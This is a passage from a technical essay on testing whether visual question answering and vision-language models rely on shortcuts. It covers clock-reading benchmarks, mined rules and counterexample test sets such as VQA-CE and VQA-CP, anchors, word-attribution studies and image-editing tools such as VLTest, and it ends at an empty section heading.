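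Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when they changed only the viewpoint or the lighting. This suggests testing whether a model that seems to read clocks gives the same answer when the camera moves. The test has to include clocks set to different times, because a model that always answers "10:10" would otherwise pass.

### How well current models read clocks

ClockBench, a test created by Alek Safar, contains 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored dials or only an hour hand. When it appeared in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of any model, 13.3%, while five people averaged 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The median error was three minutes for the people, one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. Answering "10:10" every time would also give a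 median error of about three hours if the clocks' true times are evenly spread.

Grok 4 had a different fixed answer, which was to call the clock invalid. It gave this answer for 63.3% of all the clocks in ClockBench and read only 0.7% correctly. The benchmark includes 37 clocks that show impossible times, which models are supposed to identify as invalid. Because Grok 4's answer was correct for many of these, The Decoder notes that it technically gave the most correct answers of all.

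By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had raised the best score to 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which puts people at about 90%. Part of the rise may reflect a change in scoring. The percentages at launch match scoring out of 143 clocks, the number that show possible times, whereas the later ones match scoring out of all 180. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is 18.9% in a later ranking on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, up from 13.3%.

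If the later scores include the impossible clocks, a model could get 21% by calling every clock invalid. GPT-5.4 scored well above that. Even if it identified all 37 impossible clocks, it must have read at least 54 of the other 143 (38%) correctly. The improvement is real but uneven across models. In the same ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9%. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4% and its "thinking" version 14.4%, so more reasoning again didn't guarantee a better reading.

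More recent results come from studies that use vision-language models to check image generators. Güzelant and colleagues built a generator that draws clocks showing a requested time. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to read the clocks, choosing them for their performance on ClockBench, along with ItsAboutTime, a smaller network designed only to read clocks. They counted a reading as a match if both hands were within 6 degrees of their requested positions, which is one minute for the minute hand.

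| Reader | Quarter hours | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

A mismatch can mean that the generator drew the wrong time or that the reader misread it, and these percentages include both errors. When people checked 100 of the clocks set to quarter hours, 75.3% of their readings matched, close to the result from ItsAboutTime. This suggests that roughly a quarter of those clocks did show the wrong time.

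The other 48 times had minutes that weren't multiples of five, such as 7:13. The specialised reader did as well on these as on quarter hours, so the generator had probably drawn them about equally accurately. ItsAboutTime is very unlikely to match the requested time by chance, so about 78% of these clocks probably showed the requested time. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the request for only 51%, so it must have misread at least a quarter of all the clocks. Claude Opus 5 must have misread at least 30%.

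These errors could come from another rule, which is to round to a quarter hour when the minute hand is near one. Answering "7:15" for a clock at 7:13 would count as wrong. But the models may also just be imprecise, with errors in both directions that matter less when the correct time falls on a prominent mark on the dial. Checking the answers would settle this, because rounding would produce too many times ending in 00, 15, 30 and 45. The prompt may also have made the task harder by asking for only the time, with no explanation.

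Cazzaniga obtained more consistent readings by asking GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 where the shorter hand and the longer hand pointed, instead of asking for the time. Because this prompt distinguishes the hands by length, their thickness should matter less. The two models put 96.0% of the clocks in the same category, and in a second set of pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on 97.3%. The test was more lenient than the previous one, since it allowed an error of five minutes and all the requested times were multiples of five.

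Two models that both tended to read clocks as 10:10 would agree even when they were wrong, but another part of the experiment makes a strong shared bias unlikely. When Cazzaniga gave the generators a drawing of clocks with the hands in the right places, the two models read only 5% of the clocks in the resulting pictures as 10:10, and in 75% of the pictures their readings matched the requested times for all three clocks. Models that answered "10:10" as often as Qwen2.5-VL-72B did in 2025 could not have produced those readings.

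## Checking a rule against counterexamples

If a rule is usually right, any model that does well will mostly give the same answers as the rule, whether or not it follows the rule. The informative cases are counterexamples, which match the rule's antecedent but have a different correct answer. On a counterexample, a model that follows the rule gives the rule's answer, while a model with the skill the question is meant to test gives the correct one. A model may also give a third answer, which is evidence that it neither follows the rule nor has the skill.

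The racket rule from Dancette and colleagues, {what, sport, racket in the image} → tennis, has very few counterexamples. It matches 667 training cases with a confidence of 98.05%, which leaves 13 exceptions, and 291 validation cases with a confidence of 98.97%, which leaves 3. A model that always answered "tennis" would score about 99% on these 291 validation questions, so a model that could recognise sports would score at most about one percentage point higher.

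One of the three is the earlier question about the sport field in the background, whose correct answer is "soccer". Two models that receive the image, UpDown and VilBERT, answered "tennis", as the rule predicts. A question-only model answered "baseball". The image therefore probably affected the first two answers, but one question isn't enough to tell whether the racket, a tennis court or a player's clothes had this effect. The models may also have overlooked the words "in the background" and named the sport in the foreground.

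### Pooling the exceptions

Dancette and colleagues collected many more exceptions by using all their rules at once. Their test, VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), divides the VQA v2 validation set into three parts. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions (30%) for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The researchers label another 147,681 questions (69%) easy because at least one matching rule is right. The test leaves out the other 3,375 questions, which match no rule. VQA-CE can evaluate any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining it.

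An exception to the racket rule is a counterexample only if every other rule it matches also gives the wrong answer. If any of them gives the correct answer, the question counts as easy. The easy set is therefore broad, since a question can match dozens of rules.

To combine their rules into a single classifier, Dancette and colleagues kept the most confident rule that gave the correct answer for each training example, which left 115,718 distinct rules. Given a new question, the classifier adds up the confidences of the matching rules for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If no rule matches, it answers "yes". The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of several neural networks.

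| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules combined | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Image-only | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 |
| Question-only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 |
| UpDown | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| VilBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

The classifier scores zero on the counterexamples by construction. SAN applies attention to a grid of image patches, while the three models below it work from objects found by a detector. VilBERT was also pretrained on a large collection of captioned images. All four models score about 29 points lower on the counterexamples than on the whole set, which Dancette and colleagues take as a sign that they exploit shortcuts.

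The test can also distinguish models with similar overall scores. BLOCK, which combines the question with the image in a more elaborate way, beats UpDown by 0.37 points overall but trails it by a point on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK is better at picking up shortcuts.

### Other reasons for a low score

A model could do worse on the counterexamples without using any shortcut, because they differ from the other questions in several ways. For example, most yes/no questions, which models answer best, are in the easy set. *Debiasing Visual Question Answering via Ensemble Gradient Detection and Iterative Attention Forgetting* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that UpDown's accuracy on VQA v2 is 81% for yes/no questions, 42% for questions about numbers and 56% for the rest. We would therefore expect UpDown to score between 42% and 56% on a set with no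 yes/no questions. It scores only 33.91% on the counterexamples, so the mix of question types can explain much of the drop but not all of it.

The fixed list of answers may explain some of the rest. The rules can predict only about 3,000 answers, so a question whose correct answer is missing from the list will almost certainly be a counterexample. A neural network that chooses from a similar list will also get it wrong, however accurately it recognises what is in the image. If coverage in v2 is similar to the 92% in v1, about 17,000 validation questions have correct answers that aren't on the list, and they could make up as much as a quarter of the counterexamples.

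Some counterexamples are mistakes in the data. Dancette and colleagues looked through the counterexamples and report that only a minority were ambiguous or wrongly annotated, but they give no count. Others exist because the detector named the wrong object. In the rerun with COCO's annotations, UpDown scored 37.77% on the counterexamples, about four points higher than before but still far below its overall score. Detector errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

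A correct answer to a counterexample doesn't prove that a model used the image. The question-only model gets 11.59% of the counterexamples right without the image, so it must be using patterns in the questions that the rules can't express, such as word order or combinations of more than four words. UpDown beats the question-only model by 18 points on the easy questions and by 22 points on the counterexamples, so having the image helps at least as much where the rules fail.

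### Which wrong answer the model gives

A more direct measure is how often a model's wrong answers match the rule's answer. UpDown loses about two thirds of the available credit on the counterexamples, equivalent to about 42,000 wrong answers. The case for shortcuts is strong if most of its wrong answers are the ones the rules predict, as "tennis" was for the soccer field, but if they are scattered over many other answers, the questions may just be hard.

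Dancette and colleagues don't report this share for the whole set. To calculate it, a researcher would have to pick one predicted answer per question, since the matching rules often predict different answers. The answer with the most votes in the combined classifier would be a natural choice. Some matches still wouldn't mean the model had learned the rule, because the rule's answer is usually plausible. For example, a model that mistakes a badminton racket for a tennis racket will answer "tennis" even if it has learned no rule about rackets.

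Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, report something close to this measure. They worked with GQA, a dataset whose questions a program generated from detailed annotations of real photographs. GQA sorts its questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of a rose. Kervadec and colleagues kept the groups with the most uneven answers and called an answer rare if it occurred no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. "Red" would be a common answer for roses and "blue" a rare one. Their test, GQA-OOD, scores the common and rare answers separately. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the bulk of the training data.)

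LXMERT, a pretrained transformer like VilBERT, gave one of the common answers to 25% of the questions whose correct answer was rare. It got about half of these questions right, so common answers account for roughly half of its errors. Under a stricter definition that counted only the rarest answers as rare, it gave a common answer 42% of the time.

Kervadec and colleagues also tested whether a known bias affects accuracy on rare answers. They trained UpDown once on the balanced version of GQA and again on the raw version, which has stronger regularities. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%. On the rarest answers, the model trained on the balanced data scored 24.6% and the model trained on the raw data scored 18.3%. Accuracy on exceptions can therefore show that a model relies on regularities when overall accuracy does not, although no single wrong answer proves it.

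Another of their experiments suggests why models fall back on common answers. They trained a small transformer on the same questions but gave it the annotated objects in each photograph, so it didn't have to recognise anything. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. The model could still have learned the regularities in the questions, but it needed them less because it had reliable information about the image. For models that work from real images, poor recognition may contribute to the problem as much as the uneven distribution of answers does.

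### Full agreement on a handful of cases

Dancette and colleagues also looked for the particular rules a model might be following. For each rule, they calculated the agreement, which is the share of matching validation cases in which the model gives the rule's answer. They list 11 rules for which UpDown and VilBERT both have 100% agreement.

The rule {sport, this, what, skateboard in the image} → skateboarding matches 31 cases with 87.1% confidence, so it is right in 27 and wrong in 4. Both models answered "skateboarding" all 31 times. The question-only model never did, and mostly answered "baseball". This is good evidence that the answer depends on something in the image. But any competent model would answer "skateboarding" in the 27 cases where that is correct, so only the 4 exceptions show whether the models follow the rule.

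Not all four counterexamples are fair tests. In one, the question is about the clothes of a man in a basketball outfit, so answering "skateboarding" does look like a shortcut. In another, the detector had labelled the scooter as a skateboard. UpDown and VilBERT also rely on a detector of this kind, so they may have received the features of a skateboard and answered accordingly.

Other rules in the list have even fewer exceptions. The earlier rule for the answer "tennis racket" has three matches, two of which are exceptions. All 11 rules together have 142 matches and 25 exceptions, and no single rule has more than 7 exceptions.

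With so few cases, a model can agree fully with a rule by coincidence. Suppose a model doesn't follow the rule. Where the rule is right, the model gives the correct answer with probability r, and where the rule is wrong, it happens to make the same mistake with probability q. For a rule that is right k times and wrong m times, the chance of full agreement is

P = r^k · q^m

if the cases are independent. The table shows the result for five of the rules under two sets of assumptions. The first has r = 0.9 and q = 0.3. The second has r = 0.98 and q = 0.6, which represents a better model and exceptions on which the rule's answer is more tempting.

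| Answer of the rule | Matches | Exceptions | P, first assumptions | P, second assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surfing | 55 | 7 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| skateboarding | 31 | 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| beach | 10 | 1 | 12% | 50% |
| bathroom | 5 | 1 | 20% | 55% |
| tennis racket | 3 | 2 | 8% | 35% |

These chances apply to a rule chosen in advance, but Dancette and colleagues picked the rules with the highest agreement from about 1.12 million. If 10,000 of those had five matches and one exception, like the bathroom rule, about 2,000 would show full agreement by coincidence even under the first assumptions. The small rules in the list therefore provide almost no evidence about the models. The surfing and skateboarding rules are better candidates, but how much better depends on how likely the models were to give the rule's answer in the 11 exceptions to these rules without following the rule.

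A stronger test would fix the rule first and then collect new exceptions to it. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that gives the rule's answer on 4 exceptions out of 4 might still do so only 47% of the time in general. To show that a model follows a rule in at least 90% of exceptions, a researcher would need it to give the rule's answer on 29 in a row. The validation set has only three exceptions to the racket rule, but more photographs of rackets in front of other sports fields wouldn't be hard to find.

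### Changing the training data

An older test, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), creates exceptions by rearranging the dataset. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) pools the training and validation questions and groups them by their first few words and their answer. For example, all questions starting "What color is the" with the answer "white" form one group. Each group then goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. In the version based on VQA v1, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

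Models did far worse on the rearranged data. In the version based on v2, the accuracy of the 2016 VQA Challenge winner fell from 59.71% to 36.33%, and that of a question-only model fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to stop models from learning shortcuts. One such method, RUBi, adds a question-only branch during training and removes it before testing. The branch makes the main model learn less from questions whose answers can be guessed from the wording alone.

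Dancette and colleagues applied seven such methods to UpDown and trained the resulting models on the ordinary VQA v2 data. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of five of them. The VQA-CP scores come from models trained on VQA-CP.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | All of VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 39.74 | 33.91 | 63.52 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 32.25 | 61.88 |
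| LMH | 52.05 | 34.26 | 61.15 |
| LMH + CSS | 58.95 | 34.36 | 53.55 |
| LfF | 39.49 | 34.27 | 63.57 |
| RandImg | 55.37 | 34.41 | 63.34 |

The seven methods gain up to 19 points on VQA-CP, but on the counterexamples their changes range from −1.66 to +0.50 points. LMH with CSS, which scores highest on VQA-CP, also loses 10 points on the whole validation set. VilBERT, which uses none of these methods, beats UpDown by more than 5 points on the counterexamples.

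Dancette and colleagues suspect that the methods work by exploiting the way VQA-CP was built. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) had already described the problem in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. For a given type of question, the common answers in VQA-CP's training set are roughly the rare ones in its test set, and vice versa. A method can therefore raise its score by steering the model away from answers that were common in training. Most researchers also tuned their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set.

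To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues designed some deliberately crude methods. One ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. On some types of question, such methods beat the best published results. Another, RandImg in the table, pairs training questions with random images and penalises the model for giving the correct answers to those questions. Teney and colleagues say they designed their baselines to have no practical use, yet RandImg has the largest gain of the seven methods on the counterexamples.

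VQA-CP's construction is the better-supported explanation for the poor results on VQA-CE. Another possible explanation is that most of the methods target shortcuts in the question, while most of the mined rules combine words with objects. But the methods also fail on tests of question-based shortcuts. On GQA-OOD, for example, RUBi lowered UpDown's accuracy on rare answers from 42.1% to 35.7%.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tested several kinds of shortcut separately. They re-split VQA v2 at random and built nine test sets of questions whose answers are rare for their question type, a keyword, an object in the image, or a combination of these. They called the benchmark VQA-VS, for "varying shortcuts". UpDown scored 65.20% on ordinary test questions, 32.43% on those with a rare answer for their question type, and 33.39% on those with a rare answer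 for the main object. It scored 46.45% on those with a rare answer for a question type combined with an object, the form closest to the racket rule. LMH raised the question-type score by one point but lowered the average over the nine sets by about the same amount.

Si and colleagues also raised the share of training examples with common answers while keeping the size of the training set constant. UpDown's accuracy on rare answers fell substantially, and its accuracy on common answers stopped improving once examples with common answers made up about 30% of the data. This links errors on exceptions to regularities in the training data more directly than a low test score can. However, some of the fall must have occurred simply because the model had fewer examples of rare answers to learn from.

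The four tests differ in what they require and in how much UpDown loses on them.

| Test | Exceptions | Training | Accuracy on comparison questions | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | Different common answers for each question type | New training set | 63.5 | 39.7 |
| GQA-OOD | Rare answers within a narrow group | Ordinary GQA | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| VQA-VS | Rare answers, selected in nine ways | New training set | 65.2 | 32.4–56.9 |
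| VQA-CE | Every matching rule is wrong | Ordinary VQA v2 | 63.5 | 33.9 |

For GQA-OOD, the comparison questions are those with common answers. For VQA-VS, they are the ordinary test set, and for the other two, the VQA v2 validation set. The losses measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Han and colleagues still built on UpDown in 2025. Their method is meant to detect several kinds of bias during training, and it repeatedly hides parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the question. They report 62.78% on VQA-CP, 46.54% on the rare answers in GQA-OOD and 35.93% on the counterexamples in VQA-CE. The last figure is 2 points higher than UpDown's, but accuracy on the easy questions fell by nearly 13 points, to 63.98%.

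A model with these two VQA-CE scores could reach at most 56.3% on the whole VQA v2 validation set, even if it answered every unmatched question correctly. But Han and colleagues report 65.47% for their method on that set in one table and 64.39% in another, so either the scores come from differently trained copies of the model, or some of them are wrong.

VQA-CP and VQA-VS don't suit vision-language models well, because both tests depend on controlling a model's training data. In 2021, Dancette and colleagues left VilBERT out of their VQA-CP results because its pretraining had included balanced data. VQA-CE and GQA-OOD need no special training set, so a researcher can run them on a vision-language model after deciding which free-text answers count as correct. But these tests use exceptions to patterns in VQA v2 and GQA, and a general model may have learned its shortcuts from other data.

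Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to other data. *OODBench* (2026) compares accuracy on typical and atypical data, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 86.72% on the typical data and 58.92% on the harder atypical set. As with VQA-CE, this drop could come from shortcuts or from harder images. Testing models without a usable image can reveal one kind of shortcut, which is answering from the text alone. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 models with blank images and estimates the effect of such language-only shortcuts at about 15% in the open-source ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images for three models and found that many of the scores that held up came from constant answers that happened to match common labels.

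The most direct evidence for vision-language models comes from studies that report which wrong answer a model gave. On the altered animals described earlier, 94% of the wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. To apply this measure to ordinary photographs, a researcher could mine rules from half of a model's answers, find the cases in the other half where those rules are wrong, and count how many of the model's errors in those cases match the rules' predictions. The rules would come from the model under test, so it wouldn't matter whether its shortcuts began in VQA v2 or somewhere else.

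## Checking a rule by changing the question or the image

A researcher who can run the model can test a rule by changing one thing at a time, whereas a counterexample found among existing photographs usually differs from ordinary ones in several ways at once. Suppose a model answers "tennis" when asked "What sport is this?" about a photograph of a tennis match. If the researcher erases the racket and the answer changes to "soccer", the racket helped cause the first answer, provided the edit changed nothing else. Recorded answers can't establish this, because rackets and tennis courts nearly always appear together.

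A researcher can keep a rule's antecedent and change everything else, to see whether the antecedent is enough for the answer, or change only the antecedent, to see whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results. For example, a model might answer "tennis" whenever it detects a racket or a net. It gives that answer whatever the background if a racket is in view, so the racket is enough. But it still answers "tennis" when the racket is removed and the net remains, so the racket isn't necessary.

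Checking a rule by changing the question or the image requires hundreds or thousands of new answers, whereas mining can use saved ones, even from a model its developer has withdrawn. Most of the methods below need only the model's replies to questions and images, so they also work on models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, automated the search for a part of the input that is enough for an answer. They call such a part an anchor. Let x be one input, f(x) the model's answer to it, and c a set of conditions that x meets, such as "the question contains 'What'". A program creates many altered versions z of the input. Then

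precision(c) = share of the altered inputs meeting c for which f(z) = f(x)

coverage(c) = share of all the altered inputs that meet c

The definition of coverage follows *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which describes the later, standard version of the method. Precision resembles a rule's confidence, but it is measured on variations of a single input instead of a dataset, and it does not depend on whether the answer is correct. An anchor containing every word in the question would have perfect precision but almost no coverage, so it would explain nothing. The 2016 version looks for the shortest anchor with a precision of at least 95%, and the later version for the one with the largest coverage.

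The search adds one condition at a time:

1. The program starts with an empty rule and lists the conditions that the input meets, for example one for each word in the question.
2. It adds each unused condition to the current rule in turn, which gives a set of candidates. For each candidate, it generates altered inputs, runs the model on them and estimates the precision.
3. If any candidate reaches the target, the program returns the one with the largest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the candidate with the highest precision and repeats step 2.

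There are too many altered inputs to try them all, so the program estimates precision from a sample. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from n independent samples is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Keeping that chance below 5% for an error of 5 percentage points takes about 600 samples. A six-word question has six candidates in the first round, so measuring all of them this carefully would take about 3,600 runs of the model. The program saves runs by sampling only until one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Because it picks the best single condition in each round, it can miss two conditions that are strong only in combination.

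Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to an early VQA model that had answered "banana" to the question "What is the mustache made of?" They kept the photograph and varied the question. The search returned the single word "What". As long as the question contained it, the model answered "banana" about 95% of the time. It gave this answer to "What is the ground made of?", "What is the bed made of?" and "What is the man made of?" For the question "How many bananas are in the picture?", the anchor was "many". The model answered "2" when asked about bananas, people, zebras or planes.

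The model evidently didn't need the word "mustache". But the anchor applies only to this photograph, so in the notation of the mined rules it would be written as {what, this photograph} → banana. With a different photograph, "What" would presumably lead to a different answer. A researcher could compute anchors for a thousand photographs and count how often they include "What". If they often did, with a different answer each time, the model might be naming the most prominent object in reply to any "What" question. A mined rule can't express that behaviour because each rule has one fixed answer.

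### The choice of replacements

The 95% for "What" also depends on which questions the program generated. Ribeiro and colleagues used a bigram model, which picks each word based on the one before it, and trained it on the dataset's questions. All the variations they print begin with "What is", so they don't show much about how the model would answer "What time is it?" or "What color is the wall?" about the same photograph. If the generator had produced more questions like these, the precision of "What" might have been lower, and the search would have had to add another word. The variations also include "What is the picture of?", for which "banana" may be a fair answer, so high precision isn't by itself a sign of an error.

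To vary part of an image, the program has to replace it with something else. Ribeiro and colleagues divided a photograph of a zebra into superpixels, which are small regions of similar neighbouring pixels. They kept some of these and filled the rest with parts of a random image. An image classifier still labelled the results "zebra" about 95% of the time, although the part they kept had neither four legs nor a head.

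Filling the gaps with grey would have been a weaker test. Grey adds no evidence for any other answer, so a classifier might output "zebra" just because a few stripes are all that remain. A random image adds other objects that could lead to a different answer. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the random image more robust, even though the results look nothing like real photographs. In VQA, the filler can also change the correct answer. If part of a soccer field ends up next to the racket, "What sport is this?" has two reasonable answers. The precision of an anchor is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what replaced the rest of the image.

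Sampling makes anchors slow to compute for large models. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the standard method took an average of 513 seconds to explain one answer from Llama 3 8B, a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Their faster method, MAnchors, saves an unfinished rule for each input, with a precision of only 80%. When a similar input arrives, the program replaces each condition in the saved rule with the closest match in the new input, so "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. It then resumes the search, adding conditions until the rule reaches 95% precision.

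Yu and colleagues' method cut the average time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. With smaller models, which are quicker to run, it was only 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the standard method in the main experiments. The anchors for Llama became slightly longer, with 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3, and their average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The permitted chance of missing the precision target is printed as 0.6, which would let most anchors fall short of 95%, so this setting needs checking before anyone reuses it. Yu and colleagues tested the method on tables, text and image classification, but not on VQA. It could suit VQA well, because people ask many similar questions about similar scenes.

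### Which words the answer depends on

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined the Kazemi and Elqursh model, the one from which Manjunatha and colleagues mined their rules a year later. They first calculated how much each question word contributed to the answer, using a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty question x′ about the same image and moves in small steps to the real question x. At each step, it measures how sensitive the answer's probability F is to each part of the input, and adds up the results:

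IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The contributions add up to the difference between F(x) and F(x′). Unlike anchors, this calculation requires access to the inside of the model.

The words with the largest contributions were mostly general ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while informative nouns often contributed very little. For example, the model correctly answered "very" to "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It also answered "very" when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

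Mudrakarta and colleagues then deleted every word from the questions except those that were most often the largest contributor to the model's answer. With "color" as the only remaining word, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1% on VQA v1. This is less striking than it sounds, because the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no words at all. That is a score of about 27%, which a model can also get on v1 by answering "yes" to everything. Keeping "color" affected only the questions that contained it, where it prompted the model to name a colour. The paper takes the score for empty questions as a sign that the model relies largely on the image, but a constant "yes" would explain it equally well.

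After "color", the next five words in the list are "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". These words identify a question as being about a colour, a number or the presence of something. They also appear in the antecedents of many mined rules, so they give a clearer picture of the rules the model may have followed.

In another experiment, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This suggests that it often ignored the subject, but the figure is inflated, partly because yes/no questions have only two likely answers, so many answers would stay the same by chance. The altered questions also have no correct answer, and the model had no way to reject them. A person who had to answer "What color is the tweet?" about a picture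 of a red bus might well say "red" too.

The last experiment added a meaningless phrase to the beginning of every question. Three of the six phrases contained words that were important to the model's answers, and the other three didn't.

| Added phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
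| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |
| None | 61.1 |

The model had probably never been trained on questions that began with any of these phrases, so some loss was likely in every case. The harmless phrases put that loss at 5 to 11 points. The loss with the other three was 26 to 29 points, and most of the difference must come from the words themselves. "In not many words" contains "many", which normally indicates a question about a number. This is good evidence that such words help determine the answer, and it comes from a comparison that rule mining can't make. A current vision-language model would probably ignore these phrases, since people often add similar instructions to their questions.

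### Rewriting rules that keep the meaning

Unlike an anchor, which identifies changes that don't affect the answer, the rules in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describe changes that affect the answer but shouldn't. The method first finds individual rewordings that preserve a text's meaning but change the model's output, then generalises them into replacement rules that cause errors in many texts. For a VQA model, such a rule might replace "what color" with "which color". Its antecedent is the phrase it replaces, so anyone can find all the questions it applies to and count how many answers change.

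In user studies, the method found such rewordings for more texts than people did. Its rules also caused four times as many mistakes as human experts discovered. Ribeiro and colleagues report that retraining the models on reworded examples significantly reduced these errors without lowering accuracy. The tests covered several tasks, including VQA, and used models that are now obsolete.

A rewriting rule describes a weakness in the model but doesn't predict a particular answer. Replacing "what color" with "which color" might change "brown" to "yellow" for one image and "red" to "orange" for another. Testing the replacement can still show that a mined rule is too narrow or too broad. If a model answers "white" to "What color is the snow?" and "gray" to "Which color is the snow?", the word "what" belongs in the mined rule's antecedent. It doesn't belong there if the replacement never changes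 the answer, even if "what" and "white" often occur together in the data.

### Removing, replacing and adding objects

The first experiments on images hid small areas one at a time. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid, covered one cell with grey and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They did the same for questions by leaving out one word. The resulting image maps had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the human attention maps described earlier, far below the agreement between people. This may be because covering one cell hides too little. If a racket extends over ten cells, nine remain visible each time, and the answer's probability hardly changes even if the model depends on the racket.

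To test a rule about an object, a researcher needs to erase, replace or add the whole object. Erasing the racket from an image of a tennis match shows whether the answer depends on it. Replacing the racket with a baseball bat shows whether the model would choose another sport for a different object in the same scene. Adding a racket to an image of a soccer match is the most revealing test, because the rule predicts that the answer will change from "soccer" to "tennis", which is unlikely to happen by accident. The other two tests are weaker because almost any damage to the image could change the answer from "tennis" to something else.

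Software testers have automated some of these edits. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes an earlier tool, MetaVQA, that inserts or removes objects in images and checks whether the answers to counting and existence questions change as they should. If the tool adds a dog to a picture, the model's count of dogs should go up by one, so nobody has to label the new picture by hand.

The editing itself can change an answer. Duan and colleagues' tool, VLTest, edits images with a VQGAN, a network that converts a picture into a grid of codes and back. Even if the codes are unchanged, the rebuilt picture differs slightly from the original, for example in its colours or small text. In 2% to 6% of cases, these differences changed the correct answer. Duan and colleagues discarded those pictures, but the models still gave a different answer for 4% to 9% of the rest.

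If erasing rackets changes a model's answer for 12% of photographs, and rebuilding the same photographs without any edit changes it for 6%, the editing tool could account for half of the effect. Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rebuilt picture as the starting point, so both versions have gone through the same network. For the racket rule, a researcher should also erase an unrelated object of similar size, such as a bag beside the court. The new picture may also be strange enough to cause errors of its own, as may the five-legged animals and thin clock hands described earlier.

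### Changing both at once

Most of the rules that Dancette and colleagues mined combine question words with objects. To find out whether a model responds to the combination, a researcher has to compare four inputs: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the question changed, and one with both changed. VLTest does this automatically. It starts with a question that the model answers correctly, creates hundreds of variations of the image and the question, and discards those that probably change the correct answer. It tests the remaining variations separately and then in pairs.

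In one example, the model answers "brown" to the question "What color are the donuts?" It still answers "brown" if the shading of the donuts is slightly altered or if the question is reworded as "Which color do these donuts have?", but it answers "yellow" if both changes are made together.

An edit can change the correct answer, so a different answer isn't always a failure. VLTest uses another model, Llama 4 Maverick, to check each case. In the main experiment, it confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In most of the others, the correct answer had changed. People agreed with 89% to 95% of the confirmed failures in a sample. Without this check, tests of a rule would count some sensible changes of answer as evidence against the model.

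On VQA v2 questions, VLTest found 250 failures per 1,000 paired tests of Qwen3-VL-8B in which the model had handled each change correctly on its own. The figure was 176 for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B and 194 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tool looks for failures among many small variations of the same case, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the two changes interact. They measured the model's margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. If the margin starts at 3 and falls to 1 after the image edit alone and to 1.5 after the rewording alone, the separate losses are 2 and 1.5. Adding them predicts a margin of −0.5, so the model would fail even without an interaction. Only 16.5% of the joint failures with usable scores went beyond what this addition predicted. Many mined rules may also reflect separate effects that add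 up. The words "what sport" could make all sports more likely and the racket could make "tennis" more likely, without the model having learned anything about the combination.

VLTest reports a list of individual failures, each with its three comparison inputs. Two of its developers sorted a sample of 180 failures by hand into five types. The most common type, with 52 cases, was attaching an attribute to the wrong thing. These types label the errors but don't specify which questions and images will cause them.

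### Rules proposed by a language model

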